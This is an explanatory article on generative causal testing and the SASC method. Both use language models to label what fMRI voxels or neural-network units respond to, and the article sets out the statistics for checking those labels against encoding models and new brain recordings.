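# Explaining in words what a brain area or network unit responds to, and testing the explanation by experiment

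## What is being explained, and what a test has to show

A language model can describe in words what a small part of a brain responds to, and researchers can test that description by experiment. In one case, researchers recorded a person's brain activity during roughly 20 hours of spoken stories and fitted a statistical model to the activity in a cube of brain tissue 2.6 millimetres on a side. The statistical model predicted the strongest responses to short phrases such as "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples". A language model condensed such phrases into the label "food preparation". It then wrote new stories, each with a paragraph about cooking, and the person read them in the scanner on a return visit. If the label is right, activity in the cube should be higher during the cooking paragraph than during the rest of the story.

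Researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco developed this method, called generative causal testing (GCT). Other researchers use related methods to label the internal units of artificial neural networks. Such a label is a hypothesis, and researchers have to decide what it describes before they can test it. The label "food preparation" might describe a list of phrases, a statistical model or a part of the brain, and evidence about one of these can be weak evidence about another.

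### Voxels, models and units

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures the activity of nerve cells indirectly, through blood flow. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, more oxygenated blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change. This signal is called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) response. The scanner measures it separately in each small cube of tissue, called a voxel. In the GCT experiments, the scanner took a reading every two seconds, and the response peaked about six seconds after the phrase that triggered it. A voxel in these experiments holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a label for a voxel describes their pooled activity and may not fit any single neuron. Researchers also group neighbouring voxels into a region of interest (ROI), which they treat as one functional area.

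A voxel is selective if it responds more to some kinds of input than to others. Neuroscientists have usually chosen the kinds to test beforehand. They might show an animal faces, trees and houses, for example, and note which pictures make a neuron fire. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang, a neuroscientist at Harvard's Kempner Institute, warns that calling a cell that responds to a cat a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap". The neuron may respond most strongly to a pattern that the experimenter didn't think to include. Likewise, in a language study, a researcher who compares only food words with tool words won't discover that a voxel responds mainly to clock times.

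Encoding models, which are functions fitted to predict a brain response from features of the stimulus, offer a way to search more widely. A person listens to hours of ordinary stories, a computer converts the words into lists of numbers, and a regression finds the weights on those numbers that best predict the BOLD response of one voxel. The fitted model can then easily be run on any text, including phrases the person never heard. The most accurate encoding models of language take their numbers from inside a large language model, which represents each stretch of text as thousands of values with no obvious individual meaning. As a result, Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026) says that "nobody can read these models". They predict how strongly a voxel will respond to a sentence but don't show what in the sentence matters.

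Artificial networks raise a similar problem. Each unit in a network computes a number, called its activation, for every input. An engineer can read the exact activation without knowing what kind of input makes it high.

A network unit's activation and a fitted model of a voxel are both functions that take in text and return one number. Any such function is a module, and a method that explains modules can be applied to either without change. The module may differ from the target, which is the system the explanation is supposed to describe. A network unit is both the module and the target, but when someone explains a voxel, the target is living tissue and the module is a model that stands in for it.

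### Three claims behind one label

Someone who labels a voxel "food preparation" could be making any of three claims. The first is that the phrase fairly summarizes the top-ranked inputs. The second is that the encoding model gives higher outputs for text about preparing food in general, including text not used to produce the label. The third is that the tissue itself responds more to such text. Because all three claims use the same label, it is easy to collect evidence for one and report another.

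A person or another language model can check the summary just by reading the list and counting how many entries fit. But a fair summary of the list can still be a poor description of whatever produced it. "Sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples" both concern food, but they also both involve a blade, an action of the hands and an object small enough to hold, and two phrases are not enough to choose among these. A longer list narrows the options but does not settle the question. Another problem is that the GCT group prompts a language model for the common theme among a set of phrases, and a model given that request tends to supply one whether or not the phrases have much in common.

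In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the day. The analysis found voxels that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. It had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some voxels passed the statistical threshold by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on artificial networks now has the same problem. They point to reports that several popular techniques produce plausible-looking explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a verbal label, the least demanding alternative is that text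 matching the label gets no more response than text that doesn't match.

Researchers can first make that comparison on the module. A helper language model, separate from the system under study, writes explanations and test inputs. For the label "food preparation", it writes some new phrases that fit and others that do not, and the researchers run both sets through the module. The explanation score is the module's mean output for the phrases that fit minus its mean output for the others, in standard deviations of the module's response. A label that happened to suit the original list but missed what raises the module's output should score poorly. The check needs no scanner or volunteers, so researchers can run it on hundreds of labels, but it tests only a function in a computer.

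Testing whether the label holds for the tissue requires a new recording. GCT has the helper model write a story in which each paragraph follows a different label. The paragraph written for a voxel is its driving paragraph, and the driving score is the measured response to driving paragraphs minus the response to the other paragraphs. The researchers fix the label before the model writes the story and the person reads it, so the result cannot be an artefact of the data that suggested the label.

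A little arithmetic shows how a label can succeed on the model and fail on the voxel. Let the model's error on a piece of text be the measured response minus the predicted response. Then, comparing text that fits the label with text that does not,

measured difference = predicted difference + difference in the model's average error.

A favourable result on the model applies to the voxel only to the extent that the last term is small, and there are good reasons to expect that it often isn't. The 1,500 voxels that the GCT group chose to explain were among the better predicted, yet predicted and recorded responses to held-out stories correlated at only 0.35 on average. Noise in the recording and error in the model both lower this correlation, which alone can't show how much each contributes. The generated stories also contain paragraphs packed with a single topic, unlike the podcast stories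 used to train the encoding model. The GCT group found that predictions for such paragraphs tend to be too extreme, which makes the error larger for the text that fits the label.

Two voxels from one participant, each tested with six stories, show how much measured responses can differ from a model's predictions. The encoding model predicted a driving score of 1.61 standard deviations for a voxel labelled "food preparation" and 1.38 for one labelled "surprise", so the two labels look about equally good from the predictions alone. In the scanner, the "food preparation" voxel scored 0.60 and the "surprise" voxel scored −0.14.

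For an artificial unit the error term vanishes. The module is the unit, so running text through the module is already a measurement of the target, exact and repeatable as often as anyone likes. What is true of the module is true of the target by identity. The researcher still has to worry about whether the test text is a fair sample of what the label covers, and whether some other label would do better, but there is no further experiment corresponding to the trip back to the scanner. (If someone explains a simplified model of the unit in place of the unit itself, the gap opens up again.)

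When a label passes the test in the scanner, this shows only that text written to the label raised the region's response above its level for the other paragraphs. Microsoft Research therefore overstates the result when it describes GCT as a test in which the region "lights up only if the explanation is right". Suppose the cube of tissue in the opening case responds to any skilled action of the hands. It would respond to a paragraph about chopping vegetables, so the label "food preparation" would pass despite being too narrow. To show that food is what matters, a researcher has to compare the responses to paragraphs about cooking and paragraphs about carpentry. A failure doesn't always refute the label either, since a noisy recording can hide a real effect.

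### The procedure in order

The steps below follow GCT. For a unit in an artificial network, the first step is unnecessary because the unit is already a module, and the later measurement is just another run of the network.

1. Record the person's brain responses to many hours of natural stories, and fit an encoding model to each voxel. Keep the voxels whose responses the model predicts well on stories it was not fitted on.
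2. Run the n-grams from the stories (runs of n consecutive words, here one to three) through the module, and rank them by its output.
3. Give a sample of the top-ranked n-grams to the helper model and ask for several candidate explanations, each a short phrase.
4. Have the helper model write text that fits each candidate and text that does not. Run both through the module and keep the candidate with the highest explanation score.
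5. Have the helper model write new stories with a driving paragraph for each chosen voxel or region. Check that the paragraphs match their explanations and that they raise the module's output.
6. Present the stories to the same person in the scanner and compute the driving scores. Compare each score with what chance would produce, and allow for the number of voxels tested.
7. Where an explanation fails, find out whether the text, the encoding model or the explanation is at fault. Where it passes, test it against rival explanations that predict the same result.

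Steps 2 to 4 produce the label and check it on the module. Only step 6 tests the label against new recordings from the brain.

### Where the method came from

According to Microsoft's project page for the research, the brain side of this work starts with a 2016 study by Alexander Huth and colleagues. They fitted encoding models to voxel responses to natural speech, using word features that a person can interpret. They found that different areas of cortex are selective for different categories of meaning, in a complex and overlapping arrangement. The resulting map was easy to read because the features were. Features from deep learning later predicted the responses much better, but people could not interpret them in the same way. Researchers could still rank n-grams by a model's output and read the top of each list, but this is slow for thousands of voxels, and the label depends on who is reading.

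The same group also built encoding models that need no separate labelling, because their features are a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about the text. Each weight belongs to a question in plain English. Microsoft reports that a version with just 35 questions predicted brain responses better than existing baselines, including opaque models. The weights still describe the fitted model, so a claim about the brain needs a follow-up experiment just as much as a GCT label does.

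Meanwhile, researchers studying artificial networks had begun to automate the labelling. MILAN, published in 2022, generated captions for individual units in vision networks. In 2023, two methods used large language models for this. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another. Singh and colleagues introduced SASC (short for "summarize and score"), which explains any module that takes text. GCT uses SASC to produce its labels.

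Making stimuli to order for a brain has a separate history. From 2018 onwards, several groups used models of the visual system to construct images that would strongly excite chosen neurons. In 2023, Tuckute and colleagues used language models to find sentences that raised or lowered activity across the brain's language network. These studies could show that a stimulus worked without explaining why in words. In GCT, the helper model writes the story from a verbal explanation, the label, so the result in the scanner is evidence for or against that label.

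The GCT group posted its study as a preprint in October 2024, calling its method GEM-V, and renamed the method generative causal testing in March 2025. On June 25, 2026, Microsoft Research announced that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the paper. The announcement linked to the preprint, and as of early October 2026 the journal version does not appear to be out.

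## Fitting a predictive model of the brain and choosing what to explain

GCT starts by fitting an encoding model to each voxel. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) fitted such models to recordings from three people. Each person heard about 20 hours of stories over 20 scanning sessions, which gave roughly 33,000 readings per voxel. The recordings are public, and LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe them in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*.

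Although three people is a small sample for psychology, the hours of recording per person matter more to the fit than the number of people, because every voxel gets its own model, fitted only to that person's data. Antonello (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, found that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of recording, so going from 10 hours to 20 helps about as much as going from 5 to 10.

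### From words to a predicted response

The researchers ran transcripts of the stories through two language models, LLaMA and OPT, each with 30 billion parameters. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which represents the current word, in the context of the words before it, as a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers used these numbers as the features of the encoding models. They took them from layer 18 of LLaMA and layer 33 of OPT because earlier work had found that these layers predicted brain responses best. Each voxel has two encoding models, one for each language model. GCT uses the LLaMA one to explain single voxels and the OPT one to check that the predictions don't depend on the choice of language model.

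Words occur at irregular times, usually several between one scanner reading and the next. Lanczos interpolation, a standard resampling method, turns the word-by-word features into one list of features per reading by taking a weighted sum in which the words closest in time to the reading count most.

The blood response also lags behind the words. To allow for this, the model receives the features from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds before each reading, with a separate set of weights for each delay. If x(t) is the list of features at time t, in seconds, the predicted response is

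ŷ(t) = w₁·x(t − 2) + w₂·x(t − 4) + w₃·x(t − 6) + w₄·x(t − 8)

where each w is a list of weights and the dot means "multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results". With separate weights, the regression can find how the response rises and falls in each voxel instead of assuming one shape for the whole brain. The recipe is still in use: *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) combines the same resampling method with five delays.

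Several thousand features at four delays make tens of thousands of weights per voxel, which is about as many as there are readings to fit them to. Ordinary regression would use that freedom to fit the noise. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σₜ (y(t) − ŷ(t))² + λ‖w‖²

where y(t) is the measured response, ‖w‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions flatten out. Researchers usually pick λ by trial: Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, who used recordings from the same three people, tried 12 values between 10 and 10,000 and selected the best by cross-validation within the training stories.

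When two features are correlated, the penalty in ridge regression tends to split the weight between them, even if the voxel responds to only one. A large weight on a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature itself drives the response.

### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers test a model on three stories that they left out of the fit. For each voxel, they correlate the predicted and measured responses over the course of the story. A perfect match gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the response give about 0.

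The participants heard two of the test stories five times and the third ten times, and the researchers averaged the responses over the repeats. Noise that differs from one hearing to the next partly cancels in the average, while the response to the story remains. Let ρ be the reliability of a single hearing, meaning the correlation between a voxel's responses to two hearings of the same story. If the noise is independent between hearings, the highest correlation that even a perfect model can expect against the average of k hearings is

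√( kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

Antonello and colleagues report single-hearing reliabilities averaging 0.15 for 17 voxels in one participant. At that reliability, the ceiling on a model's correlation with the measured response is about 0.39 for one hearing, 0.68 for the average of five and 0.80 for the average of ten. A correlation of 0.35 would be close to the ceiling for one hearing but less than half the ceiling for the average of ten, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many repeats were averaged. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on these methods, treats the repeatable share of each voxel's signal as a basic quality check, since no model can predict a voxel whose response doesn't repeat.

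Researchers can also correct a score for noise by dividing the model's correlation with the response to a single hearing by √ρ. This estimates how well the model would match a noise-free response, but the estimate is imprecise when reliability is low. When Antonello and colleagues applied this correction to responses to their generated stories, two of the 17 voxels had corrected correlations of 1.17 and 1.22, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Both voxels had reliabilities below 0.1.

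Averaging responses over repeated hearings of a story also has a drawback, because listeners already know the story after the first hearing. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, in a peer review posted on his page *Open reviews* (2026), points out that averaging tends to remove the brain's responses to novelty and favours processes that persist across repetitions. He suggests also reporting accuracy for the first hearing alone, despite the extra noise.

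### Which voxels to explain

Averaged over all voxels, the correlation was about 0.132 for the LLaMA features and about 0.128 for the OPT features. These averages are low, but researchers used an earlier model with a mean of 0.111 on the same dataset to decode some of the meaning of what a person was hearing. Correlations also varied widely between voxels, with many above 0.7.

Antonello and colleagues kept only voxels with a test correlation above 0.15, roughly the best-predicted 40%. A simple random sample of these would mostly contain the most common kinds of selectivity, so they used the fitted weights to choose a more varied sample. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the weights differ most from voxel to voxel. The first four directions, which earlier work had linked to differences in meaning, gave each voxel a position in a four-dimensional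 space. The researchers sampled 500 voxels per person, spread evenly across the region of this space that the voxels occupied.

The mean correlation of 0.35 for these 1,500 voxels corresponds to about an eighth of the variance in the averaged test responses. Even this is a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the voxels using the same test correlations, and some will have passed the threshold by luck.

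The filter makes sense if the aim is to find voxels worth a follow-up experiment. It would be a mistake to read the resulting labels as a survey of the brain, though. A voxel can fall below 0.15 because its signal is noisy, because it has little to do with language, or because it responds to something in language that the features don't capture well. The last kind might be the most interesting to a neuroscientist, and the filter throws it out with the rest. (For the scanner, the researchers later narrowed each person's 500 voxels to the 40 with the highest stability scores, a measure of how closely a voxel's two encoding models agree, and picked 17 of those by hand for variety.)

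### What good prediction leaves open

A model can predict a voxel well without working the way the voxel does. Antonello's 2023 paper goes too far in claiming that a model that is accurate across a range of new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". Some of the best arguments against this claim also come from Antonello.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, examined the idea that language models fit brain data because brains, like language models, predict the next word. They found that the representations in a language model that were best at predicting future words were worse than others at predicting brain responses. They propose instead that language models fit well because they capture a wide variety of linguistic phenomena. A regression could then succeed by picking out whichever of these a voxel tracks, and its success would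 be little evidence of how the brain produced its response.

A dispute about the timing of brain responses shows that the stronger reading can be badly wrong. Two groups had found that they could predict brain activity from a word's features well before the listener heard the word, and took this as evidence that the brain anticipates upcoming words. Antonello's 2026 *eLife* commentary, *Language Models*, describes how Inés Schönmann and colleagues reanalysed the data using two representations that cannot encode future words. One was a randomised code for the current word, and the other described only the sound. Both gave the same apparent evidence of anticipation. This happens because features of the words already spoken carry information about the next one. After "what's in a", for example, the word "name" is likely. A brain that represented only the present word would therefore produce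 the same result. The brain may still predict upcoming words, but this kind of analysis can't show that it does. Antonello writes that encoding methods are "still correlational in nature" and calls for experiments to supplement them.

A model can also predict brain responses to ordinary stories well while missing something the brain represents. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) tested this for sentence structure. "The nurse called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the nurse" contain the same words but differ in who did what to whom. The researchers wrote 108 sentences, many of which rearranged the same words like this, and scanned 30 people as they read them. For each pair of sentences, they computed how similar the two brain responses were and how similar a given model's two representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

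Over all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model showed a positive correlation, as expected when most pairs differ in their words. For the 918 pairs that shared most of their vocabulary, the correlations in the brain's language network were −0.204 for a simple average of word meanings, −0.045 for the language models, and 0.070 for a model that represented each word's role in the sentence separately. The language-model features therefore did better than an average that ignores word order, but sentences with swapped roles were still more alike in those features than in the brain responses.

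This result is limited because even the best score is small, and because isolated, carefully built sentences differ a lot from podcast stories. Fodor and colleagues also compared overall similarities and did not fit weights, so a regression might still extract information about roles from the same features. But the result shows how a model can score well on average on natural text and still miss a specific kind of information. GCT is unlikely to reveal this particular gap, since it builds its labels from phrases of at most three words.

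### Building the model from questions

Encoding models can be built from yes-or-no questions, so that there is no opaque model to explain afterward. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, call these question-answering (QA) encoding models. They started with 606 questions, some written by hand and the rest by GPT-4, such as "Does the input mention a specific location?" Language models answered every question for every ten-word stretch of the stories. The answers, coded as 1 or 0, replaced the opaque features in the regression. A selection procedure then cut the list to 35 questions that predicted well and didn't duplicate one another. Most of these are about touch, space, numbers, planning, communication or abstract beliefs.

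The 35-question model reached a mean test correlation of 0.097. Singh and colleagues report that this was 13.9% better than an older readable model with 985 word features, and the questions outperformed LLaMA features by 12.0% on average. With only five training stories, the lead over the best alternative grew to 43.4%.

The evidence that the questions outperform opaque features is weaker than it looks from these percentages. In the earlier version by Benara and colleagues, a question model performed 7% worse than the best LLaMA model. Nastase, reviewing the 2025 paper, notes that LLaMA clearly predicts better in one of the three original participants, and that the questions' lead in another disappears when all voxels are compared. Some design choices may also have favoured the questions. LLaMA was given only ten words of context, and the researchers fitted the models to 100 summary components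 of each person's brain activity, which might suit a model with few features. Nastase also reads the large gain on five stories as a difference between correlations of about 0.015 and 0.025, both close to zero.

The GCT study gives another reason for caution. Its LLaMA models, fitted directly to each voxel, averaged 0.132 in the same three people. The studies differ too much to compare this directly with 0.097, but the opaque features can probably do better than the 2025 baseline suggests. Nastase would accept that the 35 questions perform about as well as language-model features and are easier to interpret. That seems about right, and it is still striking that so few questions perform this well.

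A model built from questions is readable, but someone has to think of the questions first. If a voxel responds to something that none of them covers, the model can only approximate it with questions that overlap with it. Experts may not be much help in filling the gaps. Singh and colleagues surveyed researchers about which questions would matter, and the ranking from the 12 who replied correlated at only 0.31 with the questions' actual performance. Questions about technical terminology and cultural references predicted much better than the experts expected. By contrast, *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, 2026) stresses that language-model features capture the patterns of natural language "without explicit rules", so nobody has to list the patterns in advance.

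Readable features don't guarantee readable weights either. Another set of questions, made by mixing the original 35, could predict equally well and give each voxel different weights. Nastase observes that visual areas got positive weights for questions about texture and introspection while people were only listening, and asks what that could mean. Singh and colleagues checked the weights against new data. They wrote two hours of GCT stories for one participant, with paragraphs built around individual questions, and compared the measured responses with the weights. The mean correlation was 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels. This suggests that the weights carry information about selectivity, though mostly where the model already predicts well.

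A question's wording also tells us what a feature measures only if the model answers the question correctly. Benara and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the answers of the large ones. It agreed with them 88.5% of the time, yet the mean correlation with brain responses fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Using the small model therefore saves computation with little loss in prediction, but it also means that good predictions don't show that the model answered each question correctly.

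A newer approach looks for readable features inside the language model, so researchers don't have to write questions beforehand. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The encoding model combines these features with a measure of how unexpected the words are. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for.

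The question models also provide early evidence of how much a single label can capture. For each voxel, Antonello and colleagues compared a model using only the most predictive question with one using all 606. The single-question model was only about half as accurate on average, and the full model did better in 79% of voxels. Many voxels may therefore be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A short phrase like those GCT produces can be correct for such a voxel but leave out much of what the encoding model can predict.

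## Generating candidate explanations and scoring them on the model

Once researchers have fitted an encoding model, GCT uses SASC, the summarize-and-score method, to label it. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SASC, which needs only a module's inputs and outputs.

### The algorithm

SASC starts with a module and a body of text, called the corpus. With the settings of the 2023 study, the steps are:

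1. List every distinct n-gram in the corpus and run each one through the module.
2. Rank the n-grams by the module's output, and draw 30 at random from the top 50.
3. Give the 30 to the helper model, ask for their common theme, and collect five answers as candidate explanations.
4. For each candidate, have the helper model write ten phrases that fit it and ten that do not.
5. Run these phrases through the module and compute the candidate's explanation score.
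6. Keep the candidate with the highest score, and report the score with it.

In step 3, the helper model gets the list, the question "What is a common theme among these phrases?" and the start of an answer to complete. From a list that included "infections and gangrene", "pulled a muscle" and "burned the skin", it produced "physical injury or pain". In step 4, the prompt is "Generate 10 phrases that are similar to the concept of", followed by the candidate. A second prompt makes the same request with "not similar". Neither prompt includes the original n-grams, so the helper model can't copy them into the test.

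Singh and colleagues used GPT-3 as the helper model and three-word n-grams (trigrams). For GCT, Antonello and colleagues kept the prompts but switched to GPT-4 and n-grams of one to three words.

If f is the module, the score in step 5 is

explanation score = (mean of f over matching text − mean of f over non-matching text) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's outputs over the corpus. Take a voxel model with the candidate "food preparation", and suppose that the ten matching phrases have a mean output of 0.42, the ten non-matching phrases have a mean of 0.11, and σ is 0.20. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The score is (0.42 − 0.11) / 0.20 = 1.55. If a second candidate, "kitchen tools", had means of 0.31 and 0.11, it would score 1.00, and SASC would keep "food preparation".

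Antonello and colleagues describe the last step slightly differently for GCT. They say they kept the candidate whose generated text produced the most positive response. This picks the same label as the formula if the output for non-matching text is about the same for every candidate.

### Reading a score

With only ten phrases of each kind, the scores are noisy. If outputs within each set vary about as much as outputs over the corpus, a score has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45. The difference between two candidates' scores then has a standard error of about 0.63, so the 0.55 lead of "food preparation" in the example could easily be due to chance.

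Picking the highest of five scores also inflates the result. If all five candidates were equally good, the winner would on average score about 0.5 above its true value. Phrases on a single theme probably vary less than the corpus does, which would shrink both the error and the inflation. A researcher can remove the inflation by scoring the winner again on new phrases written by the helper model.

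Scores are also hard to compare between different kinds of module. Suppose a network unit outputs 1 for one input in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Its σ is about 0.1, so a perfect label would score about 10. A second unit that outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest has a σ of 0.5, so a perfect label would score only 2. A score of 1.5 is therefore poor for the first unit but close to the maximum for the second.

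Third, the formula gives high scores to labels that are too narrow. In the example, suppose that phrases about chopping vegetables had a mean output of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for cooking in general and 0.33 for carpentry. The label "chopping vegetables" would score 1.95, higher than "food preparation", even though the module responds to all kinds of cooking and, less strongly, to other work with the hands. The label "birthdays", which GCT produced for one voxel, may be a real case. Antonello and colleagues think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

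### Choosing the phrases to summarize

The corpus limits which labels are possible. If it contains no mathematics, SASC is unlikely to find that a module responds to mathematics. For voxels, Singh and colleagues used the podcast stories from the scanning sessions, which contain about 140,000 distinct trigrams. For a language model, they used Wikipedia articles from WikiText, which contains about 9.2 million distinct trigrams. A larger corpus covers more topics, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of distinct n-grams. In a test with random samples of WikiText, label quality stopped improving at around 100,000 trigrams. That test used modules for common topics such as sports and health, so a module that responds to something rare might need a larger corpus.

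*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) gives an example of what a corpus can miss. Others had called a feature of a language model dead, meaning that it never seemed to activate. The researchers looked at the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce and described it as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". They then used this description to activate it. SASC could not have labelled the feature from a corpus that never activated it. Researchers can't describe a voxel model from its output in this way, because it doesn't produce words.

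Using the podcast stories as the corpus should make the predictions for voxels more reliable, because the researchers fitted the encoding models to those stories. But the regression may also have fitted some of the scanner noise. If the noise happened to be high just after the storyteller said "sliced cucumber", for example, that phrase may rank too high. The top 50 of 140,000 trigrams are the top 0.04%, and such an extreme selection will tend to include phrases whose predictions are too high by accident. Scoring the label on newly written phrases reduces this problem, because the noise behind one phrase is unlikely to affect all of the new ones.

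Shorter n-grams take less compute to run but are more ambiguous. The word "left", for example, could mean a direction or a departure, and a longer phrase can make clear which. But longer phrases are more numerous, and each one is rarer. In the 2023 test described below, SASC recovered 88% of the correct answers with trigrams and 82% with two-word phrases, though the margins of error are wide enough that the real difference could be small. Even a trigram is an unnatural input for an encoding model of a voxel, because it has almost no context.

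Singh and colleagues sampled 30 of the top 50 n-grams, instead of taking the top 30, to avoid relying too much on the very highest outputs, which can be unrepresentative. Trigrams from a single sentence overlap, so one sentence could supply several of the highest-ranked entries, and the helper model might then describe that sentence instead of the broader theme. Sampling gives each of the top 50 n-grams a 40% chance of being left out, but the lower-ranked ones it includes may fit the theme less well.

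### Choosing the non-matching text

The subtraction in the formula cancels the effect of whatever the two sets of phrases have in common. For example, if a module responds strongly to any fluent English, both means rise and the score stays the same. What the score measures therefore depends heavily on what the non-matching text is about.

The instruction "not similar" doesn't specify how far the helper model's text should be from the concept, and a language model told to avoid a concept may still mention it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that badly written non-matching text could bias the score, and they suggest using a large sample of ordinary text from a general corpus instead. This would also give all five candidates the same baseline, so their scores would differ only because of the matching text. But ordinary text differs from generated phrases in style as well as topic, so the subtraction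 would no longer cancel the effect of style.

Later methods have tried more specific instructions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses a prompt for a neutral sentence on a completely unrelated topic, with no words related to the concept. This makes the two sets clearly different but the test easy to pass. For example, the label "food preparation" would score well even for a voxel that responds to any skilled handwork.

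*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes to the other extreme by having a language model edit a document to remove one named feature of its style while keeping the meaning, length, tone, topic and every other feature of style. If the output drops, the named feature is a much more likely cause than it would be if the whole text had changed. This approach suits features of style better than topics, because removing cooking from a paragraph about cooking also changes its topic. The nearest equivalent is to replace cooking with a closely related topic, such as carpentry.

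In the invented example, carpentry phrases had a mean output of 0.33. With these as the non-matching text, the score for "food preparation" would fall from 1.55 to (0.42 − 0.33) / 0.20 = 0.45, although neither the module nor the label has changed. Close comparisons like this one seem the most useful for choosing among five candidates, since the candidates come from the same list of phrases and probably have similar meanings. Distant comparisons can only rule out candidates that are badly wrong.

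### One helper model in two roles

In SASC, the same helper model writes the explanation and the text that tests it, so the score applies to the explanation as that model interprets it. If the model uses a word in an unusual way, it may do so in both steps. For example, it might summarize a list of phrases about brightness as "light" and then write test phrases about brightness. The explanation would score well, but a person might read "light" as "not heavy", and the score would not reveal the difference.

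Singh and colleagues partly checked this by replacing GPT-3 with LLaMA 2, a smaller open model, in one step at a time, so that different models wrote the explanations and the test phrases. SASC still recovered 87% of the correct answers when LLaMA 2 wrote the explanations and 85% when it wrote the phrases, compared with 88% when GPT-3 wrote both. This makes it unlikely that SASC's success depends on a model writing explanations that only it can interpret. The check doesn't rule out errors that both models share, which are plausible because they learned from much of the same kind of text.

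Another safeguard is to check whether a reader can infer the label from the text. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses a language model to write sets of five news headlines with specified levels of attributes such as emotional tone. A second evaluator sees only the headlines and estimates the levels. If the estimates don't match the specified levels, the headlines are a poor test of those levels. For SASC, a different language model, or preferably a person, could read the ten matching phrases and pick the label from a list of similar ones.

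Sanchez and Yu (2026) warn in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that the helper model's summary in GCT can oversimplify or hallucinate. (Bin Yu is also an author of the SASC and GCT papers.) They recommend negative controls, meaning cases where a sound method should find nothing. They cite a heart-disease study in which biologists reviewed an algorithm's top-ranked gene interactions mixed with mid-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which.

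The same idea would be easy to apply to SASC. Researchers could give the helper model 30 n-grams from the middle of the ranking, have it propose five themes, and score them as usual. The scores would show how high a label can score when there is no real theme to find, including how much picking the best of five raises the score.

### A test on modules with known answers

To test how often SASC is right, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules, each based on a known key phrase such as "sports news", "health" or "sarcasm". They used an embedding model called Instructor, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have related meanings. A module's output is higher when the input's list is closer to the key phrase's list. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it was essentially equivalent to the key phrase.

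They ran the test under three conditions. In the standard condition, the n-grams came from a dataset about the module's own topic. In the second, the n-grams came from a different dataset picked at random from the 54. In the third, the researchers added random noise to the module's outputs, with a standard deviation three times that of the outputs. They also ran a version that summarizes the top n-grams but skips the scoring step, so it has no way to choose among the candidates.

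| Condition | SASC | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable corpus | 88% | 75% |
| Unsuitable corpus | 67% | 54% |
| Added noise | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped in every condition, and the gain was largest with added noise, at 22 percentage points. A rough calculation shows why noise damages the summaries so much. If the outputs follow a bell curve and the helper model's list comes from the top 0.5%, the true outputs of the listed phrases average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean without noise. With the noise, they average only about 0.9, because most of the phrases reached the top by luck. The five candidates will then vary a lot in quality, so choosing well among them helps more.

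The researchers added the noise only while ranking the n-grams, though, and scored the candidates on clean outputs. Errors in a voxel's encoding model are in the fitted weights, so they affect both the ranking and the scores. If the weights make the model overestimate the response to words about food, food phrases will rank high and new text about food will score high too. The 68% is therefore a poor guide to how well SASC works with an inaccurate encoding model.

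The grading was also lenient in places. It started with automatic keyword matching, which the researchers corrected by hand. The modules for sexist remarks and for feminism had the same keywords, and so did those for grammatical and ungrammatical text. In a stricter check, the researchers used another embedding model to compare each explanation with all 54 key phrases, and 81.5% of the explanations were closest to their own.

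Two older approaches did far worse. Gradient-based search repeatedly alters an input in the direction that raises the module's output. It recovered about 9% of the answers, which fits earlier findings that such searches rarely produce text that a person would recognise as an explanation. Topic modelling sorts the corpus into groups of words that tend to occur together and picks those that best match the module's top n-grams. It recovered about 11%, even though a match with any of 25 words counted as a success. It failed mostly because all the modules shared one set of topics, and few topics were specific enough to fit any single module.

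SASC's errors were often near misses, such as "negative language and criticism" for the module built around "derogatory", but some were further off, such as "language" for the one built around "ungrammatical".

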